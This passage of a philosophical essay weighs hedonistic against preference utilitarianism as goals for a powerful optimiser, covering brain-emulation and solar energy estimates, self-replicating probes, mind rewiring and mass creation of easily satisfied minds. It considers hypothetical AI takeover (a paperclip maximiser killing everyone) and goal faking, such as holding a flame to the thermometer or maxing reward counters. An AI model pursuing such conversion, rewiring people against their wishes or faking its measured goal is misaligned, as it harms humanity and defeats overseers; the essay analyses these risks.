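| Mouse | About 1% | One cubic millimetre |
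| Human | Tiny samples from patients | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked |

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, covering a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reports that the map contains more than 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many. Mapping recently cost around $100 per neuron in zebrafish. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain nearly $9 trillion.

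Mapping a brain is not enough to create a mind. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons that steers a virtual body towards food and makes it stop to groom. Some people took this for an uploaded fly, but the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, objects in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the virtual body already had built-in routines for walking and grooming. The brain model mostly switched these routines on and off, and a random signal might have produced equally convincing behaviour. Eon Systems acknowledges that its model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

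Supercomputers can now simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on 11.2 million processor cores. It used brain scans to set how strongly regions were connected, but drew individual connections at random, so it did not copy any particular person's brain. The strengths of those individual connections never changed, so the simulated brain could not learn.

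Zanichelli and colleagues note that most of these models leave out neuromodulation, the effect of chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits behave. This omission matters to hedonists because these chemicals have a lot to do with mood and reward. A simulation without them could match many of a brain's firing patterns and still lack whatever makes an experience pleasant.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) forecasts that a coarse working model of a mouse brain will be feasible within five years and a functional digital twin of the human brain in twenty. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

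Because a converter would not need to copy anyone in particular, it could strip down an emulation of a happy person until only the pleasure was left. But an emulation without language couldn't report that it still felt good, so the designer would need a theory of pleasure good enough to replace such reports, and no such theory exists. A working design would be easy to multiply. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can be copied quickly and exactly, so the number of digital minds could grow until the hardware ran out.

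### Collectors and factories

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with light-absorbing objects. According to *F. J. Dyson* (2020), these would re-emit the energy as infrared radiation, which astronomers elsewhere could look for.

Humans have barely begun to build anything like this. The International Space Station's solar arrays generate about 100 kilowatts, and the Sun gives out more than 10²¹ times as much. The largest asteroid sample a spacecraft has brought back, from NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission, weighs about 120 grams. A full shell of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun, at one kilogram per square metre, would weigh about 2.8 × 10²³ kilograms, or 85 per cent of the mass of Mercury.

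Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. At its present rate, humanity would take nearly 3 billion years to use that much energy, but the Sun emits it in about 80 minutes. The practical route would be to use power from solar collectors to build more collectors. One square kilometre of collectors would have to double 58 times to surround the Sun, which would take 58 years at one doubling a year.

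The difficult part is making machines that can copy themselves. They would have to mine and refine rock and make all their own parts, including computer chips, without supplies from Earth. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) cites a 2022 article by Alex Ellery titled "Self-replicating probes are imminent", but nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw materials.

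### How many minds could the Sun power?

The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. That output could power about 2 × 10²⁵ brains, more than 10¹⁵ times the number of people now alive. The sunlight that strikes Earth is less than a billionth of the total, but it could power about a million times as many human brains as exist today.

Living people need far more than 20 watts. A human body uses about 100 watts, and humanity's energy use averages more than 2,000 watts per person. The calculation therefore applies to brains without bodies, or to computers as efficient as brains.

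Today's computers are much less efficient. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations per second, depending on the level of detail. At about a million per neuron, simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Good graphics chips perform roughly 10¹¹ operations per joule, so the simulation would draw about a million watts.

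Physics allows computers to use far less energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit dissipates at least k × T × ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erased a thousand bits at this minimum energy, the same simulation would need only 0.3 watts.

| What the Sun powers | Watts per mind | Number of minds | Multiple of today's population |
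|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated brains on today's chips | 1,000,000 | 4 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Brains, or computers as efficient as brains | 20 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Simulated brains near the physical limit | 0.3 | 10²⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Minds a millionth as complex, near the limit | 0.0000003 | 10³³ | 2 × 10²³ |

Conversion would not require perfect computers. With present-day chips, the Sun's energy could power about 50 billion simulated brains for every person alive, assuming that someone could build the collectors and that the simulations felt anything.

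Colder computers could do even more computing with the same energy, because the minimum energy needed per operation falls with temperature. But they would have to radiate the Sun's entire output as heat, and cold surfaces radiate slowly. At 300 kelvin, a sphere about 1.7 times as wide as Earth's orbit would be large enough. At 30 kelvin, each joule could power ten times as much computing, but the sphere would need 10,000 times the surface area.

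Pleasure may not increase in proportion to the number of minds. *How Much Should We Give a Joymachine?* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI whose joys are a hundred times as intense as ours, arrive a hundred times as fast, and run in a hundred times as many parallel streams, for a total of a million times the joy. But more speed and more streams use more energy, so only the greater intensity could raise the joy per joule. That depends on whether stronger pleasures need more computation.

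### Do pleasure and pain cost the same?

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman compares the pleasure that hedonium would produce per joule with the pain that dolorium would produce per joule. By default, he expects the two to be equal, because pleasure and pain both have to reach conscious reflection and affect memory and decisions, and so should require similar machinery. A designer could also maximize either one, regardless of how evolution balanced them in animals.

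If he is right, the future's total is positive so long as more energy goes into hedonium than into dolorium. If 60 per cent of the energy went into hedonium and 40 per cent into dolorium, pleasure would outweigh pain by 60 to 40 with H equal to D. If pain took half as much energy to produce, it would outweigh pleasure by 80 to 60.

The commenter Gwern doubts that pleasure is as easy to produce as pain. Gwern argues that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that doctors can easily cause terrible pain by stimulating nerves, while pleasure is hard to induce. If pain accompanies disorder and pleasure accompanies order, pleasure should take more resources to create and maintain. Shulman replies that pain accompanies disorder in animals because it evolved to signal damage, and that artificial minds need not work this way.

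Gwern answers that this works only for minds cut off from the world. If a mind cares about the state of the universe and has accurate information about it, making that mind happy takes as much work as putting the universe into the state it wants. This is a good point about minds that care about the world, but hedonium could consist of minds that care about nothing outside themselves, so it doesn't show that the easiest pleasure to produce takes more resources than the easiest pain.

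Knutsson (2017) objects that the question may not make sense until we define a unit of pleasure. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could name the units "fearons" and "pridons", but we still wouldn't know how many pridons equal one fearon. One proposal in the literature is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure or pain that someone can detect. But a machine might pass through a huge number of barely distinguishable states without suffering much, and Knutsson thinks some of us would feel that this was cheating.

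He also points out that H and D leave out the cost of developing and building the hardware. Even if the finished machines were equally efficient, the ones that produce pain might be easier to make.

Knutsson's objection about units seems right, and it applies to any sum of pleasure minus pain. Until somebody answers it, symmetry between H and D is at best a reasonable starting guess, and an agent that relied on it to convert the world could be wrong about whether the total would be positive.

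### How far could the probes go?

Self-replicating probes would land in a new star system, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) estimates that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could settle the whole Galaxy in about 200 million years, less than 5 per cent of the Galaxy's age. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman objected that, if copying went unchecked, the descendants of one probe could turn the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of themselves within 2 million years, and that any species able to build such a probe would see the danger.

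A converter would have to stop its probes from copying themselves at some point, because the probes aren't hedonium unless they are themselves blissful. In principle this needn't slow their spread, since the instructions for building hedonium would add almost nothing to a probe's weight. The probes could spread at full speed and begin the conversion once there was nowhere left to spread.

The Galaxy gives out a few tens of billions of times as much light as the Sun, enough to power more than 10³⁵ brains at 20 watts each. The expansion of the universe limits how much more could be converted. Distant galaxies are receding ever faster, so even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light could reach only those within a finite distance, as *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) explains. On current measurements that distance is roughly 16 billion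 light years, which covers about 5 per cent of the volume astronomers can observe. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would get half as far and reach an eighth as many galaxies. Pearce thinks accelerating expansion would probably stop a utilitronium shockwave somewhere beyond our local supercluster of galaxies, though he warns that cosmology is in flux.

Expansion also makes delay cheap. Each year of waiting puts only about one five-billionth of the reachable volume out of range.

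Other civilisations could be a tighter limit if they have already filled some of the galaxies in between. Galaxies full of Dyson swarms should look unusually bright in infrared, and astronomers have not confirmed any. This may mean that no other civilisation is within range, or that conversion on this scale is harder than it seems in theory.

### Perfecting planets or spreading out

In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) argues that hedonium-producing robots would not fully optimise each planet they reached. He assumes that experiences have convex costs, meaning each further improvement takes more resources than the one before. Robots that maximised total welfare would then produce a mixture of mediocre experiences, or "potatium".

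A small model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose reaching a planet takes 4 units of resources, and filling it with experiences of quality q takes another q² units, where perfect quality is 10. The converter has 1,040 units.

1. A perfect planet costs 4 + 100 = 104 units. The converter can afford ten of them, for a total quality of 100.
2. A planet of quality 2 costs 4 + 4 = 8 units. The converter can afford 130, for a total of 260.
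3. A planet of quality 1 costs 4 + 1 = 5 units. The converter can afford 208, for a total of 208.

The best choice is a quality of 2, far below perfection. Spreading out produces more because the first improvements to a planet take few units and the last ones take many. If each point of quality took a flat 10 units instead, perfect planets would again produce 100, and planets of quality 2 would produce only about 87. Perfection also becomes a better choice as travel takes more units. In this model the best quality is the square root of the number of units needed to reach a planet, so at 100 units per trip the converter should perfect every planet it reached.

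The argument works only if enough new planets are within reach. With only 40, filling them all to quality 2 leaves most of the budget unused, and the converter does better by raising each to about 4.7. With only ten, it can perfect them all.

A deadline has a similar effect. Trammell concludes that over a finite time horizon the robots would generally bring planets closer to the optimum, because expanding through space has diminishing returns. If probes spread at a constant speed, the sphere they fill grows by a third in volume between year 10,000 and year 11,000, but by only 3 per cent between year 100,000 and year 101,000. Planets reached near the end also have little time left to produce anything. At some point, the robots would use resources better by improving the planets they already have than by looking for more.

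Since the reachable universe is finite, a converter would probably spread out first and improve its planets later. Even the improved planets might not produce intense bliss. Running a mind uses energy continuously, and if intense pleasures use disproportionately more, a star's output could produce more total pleasure by powering a vast number of mild ones. Knutsson similarly points out that hedonium is optimised for the sum of pleasure, not its intensity. The most efficient hedonium might therefore feel like mild contentment.

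## Does preference utilitarianism protect the world as it is?

Almost nobody wants to become hedonium, whether it would feel like ecstasy or mild contentment. A preference utilitarian counts this objection in itself, while a classical utilitarian can count only the distress it causes. An agent that aimed to satisfy preferences would therefore seem to leave people alone, or at most give them more of what they already want.

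### If nobody wants it

Caspar Oesterheld defends preference utilitarianism as a goal for machines in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. Critics of such ethical goals often object that following them strictly would lead to something nobody wants, such as a dictatorship, or doctors killing patients for their organs. Oesterheld replies that if nobody wants an outcome, a preference maximiser won't produce it. If people would rather govern themselves than live under a well-meaning machine, the machine has a reason to let them. If they hate the idea of anyone trading off lives, it may have to behave as though it followed strict moral rules. Its programmers also wouldn't need to list everything people value, because the goal refers to whatever people want.

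Oesterheld adds the condition that people get their way unless other preferences are more important. He counts animals' preferences and thinks that even bacteria have very weak ones. So the weighted total of satisfied preferences is what matters, and a powerful agent could raise it without giving anyone now alive what they want.

Tomasik describes a universe with two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy, who cares twice as strongly, wants there to be none. Building no towers scores 2 − 1 = 1 and building them scores 1 − 2 = −1, so a preference utilitarian agent should build none. But if the agent can edit minds, it can make Dorothy love domino towers as much as she now hates them, and building them then scores 1 + 2 = 3. If it can create minds, it can add three more copies of Chris, and building them scores 4 − 2 = 2. Both options score higher than leaving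 things alone. Oesterheld's defence works only if the agent can't do either of these things, or if something in the theory rules them out.

### Can new preferences replace old ones?

The best-known attempt to rule out the extra copies of Chris comes from a debate about eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen argued that the pig "has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because without that demand there would be no pigs. By this reasoning, killing an animal does no harm overall if an equally happy one takes its place. Singer compares the animals to vessels that hold something precious. On the total view, breaking a vessel doesn't matter if its contents go into another, and hedonists who accept this view have to say the same about people.

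Singer thinks preference utilitarians can avoid this, because death frustrates a self-aware being's plans and its wish to go on living. A being with no wants about its future loses no more by dying painlessly than by falling asleep, because it wakes from sleep unaware that it existed before. If it died in its sleep and another animal woke in its place, nothing would have changed from the animals' point of view. Singer concludes that merely conscious beings are replaceable but persons are not.

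Even if Singer is right, this protects only part of the world. An optimiser could still replace every animal that has no idea of its own future. The same goes for newborn babies, as far as their own preferences go, since Singer accepts that humans at a similar mental level are in the same position. It is also hard to say which animals have no idea of their own future. A reply published with Singer's chapter points out that a cow walking towards better grass wants something she can only have if she is still alive when she gets there.

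The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that persons were any safer. Preference utilitarians already accept that other people's preferences can outweigh one person's desire to live, and Hart asked why the preferences of newly created people couldn't do the same. Singer answers with the debit rule, under which satisfying a newly created preference only cancels the debit incurred by creating it. People sometimes create a desire in order to satisfy it, as when they walk before dinner to work up an appetite, but Singer says they do so because they already want the pleasure of a good meal.

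McMahan argues that this reply fails. Everyone starts life with no desires, so if satisfying a new desire never does more than cancel a debit, nobody's life can be good for them as far as preferences go. He borrows Bernard Williams's distinction between desires that usually matter only if the person is going to be alive anyway, such as thirst, and desires that give the person a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to write a book. Acquiring and fulfilling desires of the second kind seems to make a life better, and if it does so for people who already exist, it is hard to see why it wouldn't for people we create.

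Singer also holds that flourishing lives have a value that doesn't depend on preferences, which is how he avoids the conclusion that nobody should have children. McMahan replies that if this value can't outweigh frustrated preferences, having a child is still wrong, because every child will have some desires that nobody satisfies. If it can, then the value in enough new lives can outweigh one person's desire to live, and people are replaceable "many-for-one". McMahan's argument seems right. Singer's theory may explain why we can't kill one person to make room for another, but an optimiser that could convert planets would create millions of new people for each one it killed.

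### Changing what people want

An agent that can edit minds could increase preference satisfaction without replacing anyone. Muehlhauser and Helm consider an extremely powerful machine whose goal is to maximise the satisfaction of human desires. It could build and run a planet-wide utopia that catered to everyone's present wishes, but it could probably achieve more satisfaction by rewiring our brains so that we were as satisfied as possible while lying quietly on the ground.

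Their first reason is that people's preferences are incoherent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will always wish they had a different drink, and it is easier to change the person than to find a drink that suits them. Their second is that people's preferences conflict. Two runners can't both win the same race, but both could get what they wanted if they wanted to lie on the ground instead. The philosopher David Chalmers had warned in 2010 against an AI that fulfils our values by changing them. People whose preferences were changed this way would not be deluded, since what they wanted would really be happening.

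Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* explains why preference utilitarians find this hard to rule out. A preference is satisfied when it matches the facts, and an agent can create a match by changing either the facts or the preference. Sometimes changing the preference seems right. If your teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, you might encourage her interest in painting. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one wants the sea and the other the mountains, it would help if one of them came to want what the other wants.

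Zinke then imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every frustrated preference and creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone connected to the machine passionately wants it to be even. If only satisfaction counts, we should connect ourselves and everyone else. In one sense the machine completely protects the world as it is, because nobody would want to change anything. But people would care about each other only in the way they care about any other fact.

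Most people would object to this, and their objection is itself a preference about which preferences they will have. Zinke replies that the machine can remove the highest-order preferences first. Before it removes Ann's dream of becoming a pop star, it removes her wish that nobody interfere with the dream, so she no longer minds losing it. But Ann didn't want anyone to tamper with her mind, and the machine acted against that wish as soon as it began, whatever she thinks afterwards. Zinke accepts something like this for a preference that protects itself, such as the wish that nobody interfere with this very wish, but points out that the new satisfactions can outweigh one violation. Suppose Ann objects with a strength of 100, and the machine gives her 1,000 satisfied preferences with a strength of 1 each. Leaving her alone scores 100, and connecting her to the machine scores 1,000 − 100 = 900.

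### Creating beings who are easy to please

An optimiser could also leave everyone's wishes as they are and outnumber them with new ones. Suppose each of the 8 billion people alive objects to conversion with a strength of 100, for a total of 800 billion. The optimiser can create simple minds that each have one easily satisfied wish with a strength of 1. Tomasik suggests the wish that 2 + 2 = 4, which is already satisfied.

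On the total view, more than 800 billion of these new satisfied preferences outweigh all the frustrated objections. For conversion to be better than keeping the world, it must create more than 1,600 billion, or more than 200 for each person, because keeping the world would satisfy the objections, which counts for another 800 billion.

Two hundred wishes is not many. Humanity uses more than 2,000 watts per person. If a mind a millionth as complex as a human brain could have a wish, it would need about one watt on today's chips, so the power that now supports one person could support 2,000 wishes. The optimiser could do even better by making the wishes stronger. This assumes that something so simple can want anything, but if a mind had to be ten times as complex, the same power could still support about the 200 wishes needed.

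The number also depends on how the optimiser compares the strength of different beings' preferences. One method gives everyone the same scale, from 0 for the worst outcome they could face to 100 for the best. Tomasik imagines a creature whose only two possible lives are eating 62 cookies and eating 63. On this scale, the last cookie matters as much as the difference between a fulfilling life and days of torture followed by death. A little over 8 billion satisfied cookie eaters would then outweigh everyone alive. Tomasik would weight preferences by intensity instead, which seems more sensible, but the calculation with 1,600 billion wishes already does that.

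Changing which preferences earn credit makes a much bigger difference. The table gives scores in billions and assumes that conversion creates 2,000 billion new satisfied wishes, each with a strength of 1.

| Rule | Keep the world | Convert it | New wishes needed to favour conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every satisfied preference earns credit | 800 | 1,200 | Over 1,600 billion |
| Existing preferences count ten times as much | 8,000 | −6,000 | Over 16,000 billion |
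| Satisfying a preference only cancels a debit | 0 | −800 | No number is enough |
| Only existing preferences count | 800 | −800 | No number is enough |

If created preferences earn no credit, people's objections outweigh any number of new minds the optimiser could make. The debit rule has this effect, but over enough generations it can favour an empty world, as antifrustrationism does. If existing preferences instead get ten times the weight, outweighing them still takes only 2,000 new wishes per person, about as many as one person's share of power could run on today's chips.

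### Informed preferences and preferences about preferences

Some repairs keep the total view but try to specify more carefully what people want. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend idealised preferences as a promising basis for a machine's goals. This could remove some of the incoherence that makes rewiring attractive. The person with circular preferences among tea, coffee and juice might settle on one after reflection.

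But idealising preferences doesn't stop an agent from changing them. Zinke says that her cases apply to ideal preferences as well as actual ones. What I would want after careful reflection depends on my brain, and a machine that can make me want to lie on the ground can presumably make me someone who would still want to after thinking it over. Idealisation does even less to prevent mass creation, because a mind whose only wish is that 2 + 2 = 4 has made no mistake that better information could correct.

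Another option is to give special weight to what people want their own future preferences to be. In Parfit's example of the addictive drug, the victim would rather not be addicted, but this wish is weaker than the cravings that follow, so it is outweighed if we simply add up preferences. If such wishes worked as a veto, it would be wrong to addict or rewire anyone who objected.

A veto would also forbid some changes that seem harmless or good. If Ann had asked her parents to leave her ambitions alone, they could not steer her towards painting. Tomasik considers a boy who wants to be a palaeontologist and grows up to prefer another career. He suggests that the boy's underlying wish was to do whatever would make him happy, so the man hasn't betrayed him. This explanation works for the boy, but an optimiser could apply it to anybody. If every particular wish is a guess about what will make us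 happy, then rewiring us to be happy on the ground respects our wishes.

A larger gap in the veto is that it protects people only from having their minds changed. It doesn't block the creation of a trillion other minds, because that changes nobody's preferences. Only people's ordinary wishes to stay alive and keep their world would count against creating those minds, and the new minds' wishes could outweigh them.

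### Attachments

In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, Michael St. Jules argues against the idea that one satisfied desire can make up for another. He adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines being married to Sam and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these attachments. In St. Jules's version, Arneson would then want only to read about science, and would happily spend his life doing so. His present life is already very good, but the pill would give him even more pleasure and more satisfied desires, and he would not be deceived about anything.

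If more satisfaction is always better for a person, Arneson should take the pill, and it might even be right to force it on him. The political philosopher John Rawls objected that theories like this treat us as "bare persons" who would abandon any loyalty for a life with greater overall satisfaction. St. Jules thinks that if Arneson cares more about Sam than about how satisfied he himself will be, taking the pill could be worse for him. St. Jules considers killing people and creating better-satisfied ones a more extreme case of the same thing.

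He proposes that we favour satisfying preferences but stay neutral about creating satisfied preferences. His reason is a version of the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as they would have us treat them. Forcing the pill on Arneson goes against his wishes at the time, even if he is grateful afterwards. Leaving him alone ignores nobody's wishes, because the person who would have loved science never exists.

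This is the best argument for the last row of the table, where only existing preferences count. Zinke had considered a similar principle, that an agent should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if that is impossible. She doubted that a pure preference utilitarian could justify it, because the natural justification is that people should determine their own preferences, which is a value in addition to satisfaction. St. Jules partly answers her by appealing only to what people want, but does so by treating their preferences as instructions to follow. An agent that follows instructions is no longer trying to produce as much satisfaction as it can.

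Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction in theories of well-being. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, describes Ronnie, who wants to dance. On the "object view", his dancing is good for him, while on the "combo view", the combination of his wanting to dance and his dancing is good for him. Van Weelden prefers the object view because it fits better with what matters to Ronnie, who looks forward to dancing, not to having a satisfied desire.

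The object view isn't enough to stop an optimiser from manufacturing desires. Van Weelden grants that the two views may agree completely about how well off any given person is. If Ronnie wakes up tomorrow wanting only to lie on the ground, lying on the ground is good for him on either view.

To rule out rewiring, we would have to add that people's actual desires determine what is valuable even in futures where nobody has those desires. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defended a version of this view, but according to a comment in BEARS, an online review service at Brown University, it can recommend "decidedly anti-utilitarian choices". For example, if everyone now loves opera and all our descendants will hate it, an agent that followed our desires would have to keep staging operas for those descendants.

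### People who don't exist yet

Counting only existing preferences also disadvantages future people, and how it does so depends on what "existing" means. If it means the preferences people have now, an optimiser would have no reason to help a child born next year, except that people alive today care about such children. It could instead mean preferences that will exist whatever the optimiser does, which would include some of the child's. But many of her later preferences will depend on her upbringing. If one school would make her love music and another would make her love football, each love depends on the choice of school, so neither would count in making that choice.

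Either way, the rule has the same problems as the prior-existence view. In one of Parfit's examples, a woman will have a child with a significant disability if she conceives now, but a different child without it if she waits three months. The rule gives her no reason to wait for the child's sake, just as the prior-existence view gives no grounds for objecting to climate damage on behalf of people who would not otherwise have existed.

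It also gives her no reason to avoid creating someone whose every desire would be frustrated. One could count new people's frustrations and ignore their satisfactions, but every life contains some frustration, so this would again count against having children.

St. Jules also accepts that preventing human extinction becomes less important, because the good lives that future people would have had don't count as a loss. Extinction could still be bad for people alive now, many of whom want grandchildren or hope that their work will last. An optimiser with this goal would therefore protect the world for as long as its present inhabitants wanted it to, and how much it did for later generations would depend on how much those inhabitants cared about them.

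St. Jules also rejects the compromise of giving new satisfaction some lesser weight, because enough of it could still justify rewiring or replacing people against their will. McMahan points out that under a purely utilitarian version of this compromise, creating enough well-off animals could justify killing an innocent person.

If someone instead says that Arneson's satisfaction before the pill and his satisfaction after it are too different to compare, then we would have no reason to prevent the change either. This view therefore gives little protection against an agent that wants to hand out the pills. Arneson himself concluded that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

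### Satisfied preferences that nobody feels

The new minds described so far could be conscious, but preference utilitarianism doesn't obviously require them to be. A preference is satisfied when what was wanted happens, whether or not anyone notices. That is why it can be wrong to shave off the eyebrows of a coma patient who will never find out. Phoebe, the physicist whose neighbour kidnapped her and put her in a pleasure machine, has grounds for complaint for the same reason.

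But if a preference can matter when nobody feels its satisfaction, perhaps the preferences of beings that aren't conscious can matter too. Tomasik considers aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. He thinks a preference utilitarian should care whether they succeed, and he is inclined to care even if the aliens aren't conscious. Companies also act as if they had preferences, but he is less willing to care about a company's goals separately from the people in it.

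Tomasik would even give a thermostat some weight, though so little that he would rather frustrate ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. That weight is negligible in everyday decisions, but it matters to an optimiser, because thermostats take few resources to make. If each one's preference counts at all, a large enough warehouse full of thermostats, kept at the temperature they are set to, is worth more than all the people on Earth. To prevent this, a preference utilitarian optimiser seems to need a minimum level of complexity or consciousness below which preferences don't count, which Tomasik mentions as a possibility. Such a threshold would increase the resources needed to create each new preference, but it wouldn't stop the optimiser from creating whichever qualifying minds needed the fewest.

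A stricter rule would count only preferences that someone is actively feeling. This has some appeal, because people have endless preferences they never think about, such as not being held upside down by an elephant's trunk, and it would be strange if satisfying these made everyone's life go brilliantly. But a person in dreamless sleep isn't actively feeling a desire to live. If only active preferences counted, killing people in their sleep would frustrate none of their preferences that count, and preference utilitarianism would lose its apparent advantage over hedonism.

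### When one optimiser gets what it wants

An AI that took over the world and achieved its goal would not necessarily produce a good outcome by preference utilitarian standards, because having a preference is different from trying to satisfy everyone's preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm mention a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. If it succeeded, the world might contain a vast number of paperclips and only one satisfied preference. Suppose the machine killed all 8 billion people, and it wanted paperclips as strongly as each of them wanted to stay alive. If each of these preferences counts for 100 points, the score would be 100 for the machine minus 800 billion for everyone else.

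The machine would have no reason to create other satisfied minds, because they would use up material that it could make into paperclips. A preference maximiser with the same powers would instead make as many minds as it could and give them wishes that took almost no material to satisfy. It would therefore have little use for a mind that wanted a galaxy of paperclips.

The paperclip machine could be an exception if it ran trillions of copies of itself to manage its factories. If each copy counted as a separate being that wanted paperclips, the machine's success would satisfy trillions of preferences. A single machine's preference might also be trillions of times as strong as a person's, if strength increased with the size of the system. There is no agreed way to tell. But these would be lucky side effects, and an AI with fewer copies or goals that were harder to achieve would satisfy preferences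 much less well.

### Counting votes inside the brain

Tomasik proposes a hybrid of hedonistic and preference utilitarianism. He compares a decision to an election among the parts of a brain. Suppose 45 per cent of the votes are for going to sleep and 55 per cent are for staying up to reply to a comment online. The person stays up, but the preference is weak, with a net majority of 10 per cent. The vote to take one's hand out of scalding water is a landslide with very high turnout. In both cases it makes little difference whether we count the individual votes or the final decision.

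The hybrid view and a purely behavioural view disagree when a mind's emotions are not properly passed on to its behaviour. Tomasik imagines a pig whose one overriding desire is to be tortured, although the torture causes it agony. In an artificial mind, this could happen if the signal from the emotional centre were reversed on its way to the part that controls behaviour. A preference utilitarian who looked only at behaviour would have to torture the pig. The hybrid view would instead count the emotional centre's original signal, which favours stopping.

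The hybrid gives a more plausible answer about the pig than either theory alone, but it gives people less control over what happens to them. Suppose your neurons would on balance accept a kick in the knee in exchange for a day at an amusement park, but you refuse. Tomasik calls overruling you "neural authoritarianism". He feels intuitively that nobody should kick you, though he also feels sorry for the neurons that miss the rides. He points out that an outsider may read your brain less accurately than you do, and that controlling people this way could make them resentful and give authoritarian leaders opportunities for corruption.

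These are good reasons for humans to respect each other's refusals, but they carry less weight for an optimiser that could read brains accurately and didn't want power for its own sake. If it simply added up the votes, it might force people into blissful lives they had refused, as a hedonist would. It could also build new circuits that voted in favour of whatever was happening to them, which would probably take fewer resources than building whole minds. Whether it should depends on whether creating a satisfied preference is good at all, and Tomasik says this isn't clear to him.

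## Is pleasure or preference satisfaction harder to specify for a powerful optimiser?

So far, we have assumed that the optimiser has a goal such as "maximise pleasure" and interprets it correctly. In practice, somebody would have to state the goal in a form that a machine could apply to anything made of atoms.

To specify a utilitarian goal for a powerful optimiser, we have to define the goal, find a way to measure it, and stop the optimiser from faking the measurement. Similarly, an engineer who wants a machine to keep a room warm has to define warmth, find a thermometer that works on whatever is in the room, and stop the machine from holding a flame under the thermometer. The goal that is easier to define, whether pleasure or preference satisfaction, may not be easier to measure or harder to fake.

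### Candidate definitions of pleasure

Neuroscience provides the most concrete definition of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an emerging consensus that pleasure is a gloss the brain adds to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. The brain adds it through activity in "hedonic hotspots" in the ventral pallidum, deep in the forebrain, and in a few other regions. An optimiser that maximised this gloss in humans could use drugs or surgery to add as much of it as possible to everything people sensed. Or it could rebuild their brains to add it to one experience that was easy to supply, such as lying on the ground. If the goal did not mention humans, the optimiser might grow hotspot tissue in vats, though a gloss with no sensation beneath it probably would not feel like anything. The optimiser would have no reason to build blissful computers or to give octopuses pleasure, because neither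 computers nor octopuses have a ventral pallidum.

A definition by function would cover more kinds of mind. Learning machines, and in some respects brains, change their behaviour in response to a reward signal, a number that goes up when things go well. If pleasure is whatever works as a reward signal, Muehlhauser and Helm think the optimiser could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds that each raise their signal to the highest number they can. The amount of pleasure in a mind would then depend on how large a number it could store, so a mind with a 128-bit counter at its maximum would have about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as much pleasure as one with a 64-bit counter at its maximum.

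Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set consciousness aside and look for a better definition for agents that learn from reward. They accept that reward corresponds to pleasure, but argue that happiness is the gap between how well things go and how well the agent expected them to go:

happiness = r + γ × V(new) − V(old)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V is its estimate of all its future reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the paper's example, Mary is on a plane and gets a free drink just before she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but her estimate of future reward falls sharply, so she is unhappy.

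Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent receives 1 unit of reward at every step forever. The correct estimate of its future reward is 10, so its happiness is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. If it receives 101 units at every step, the correct estimate is 1,010, and its happiness is 101 + 909 − 1,010, which is also 0. Daswani and Leike prove that any agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. This fits the finding that lottery winners and accident victims tend to drift back towards their earlier mood.

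An optimiser with this definition would build agents that expect terrible outcomes and can't learn otherwise. If an agent's estimate is stuck at −1,000, its happiness at each step is r − 900 + 1,000, or 100 more than its reward. If the estimate is stuck at minus a million, its happiness is 100,000 more than its reward. Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent would not do anything sensible, but the optimiser's goal would not require it to. It is also uncertain how well the definition fits human happiness. In data from a smartphone game that about 18,000 people played, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with how happy players said they were, and adding up their rewards did about as well, at 0.59.

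Psychologists often measure pleasure by asking people how they feel. Such reports would be useless as a goal for an optimiser, because it could produce them with a recording that repeats "I am ecstatic", which needs less energy than any mind. Counting only sincere reports would rule out the recording. But a report is sincere only if the speaker believes they are feeling pleasure, so this definition of pleasure relies on the concept it is supposed to explain.

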